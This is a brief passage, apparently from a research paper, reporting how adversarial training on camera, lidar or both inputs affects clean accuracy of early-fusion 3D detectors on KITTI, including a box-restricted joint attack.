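The three KITTI rows for early fusion are also comparable, except that the camera and lidar budgets have different units. Joint training lost 11% of the clean score, less than camera training (14%) or lidar training (17%), so attacking more sources during training doesn't necessarily lower clean accuracy more. Restricting the joint attack to the areas inside the cars' boxes reduced the loss to 7%, for a clean score of 0.446.
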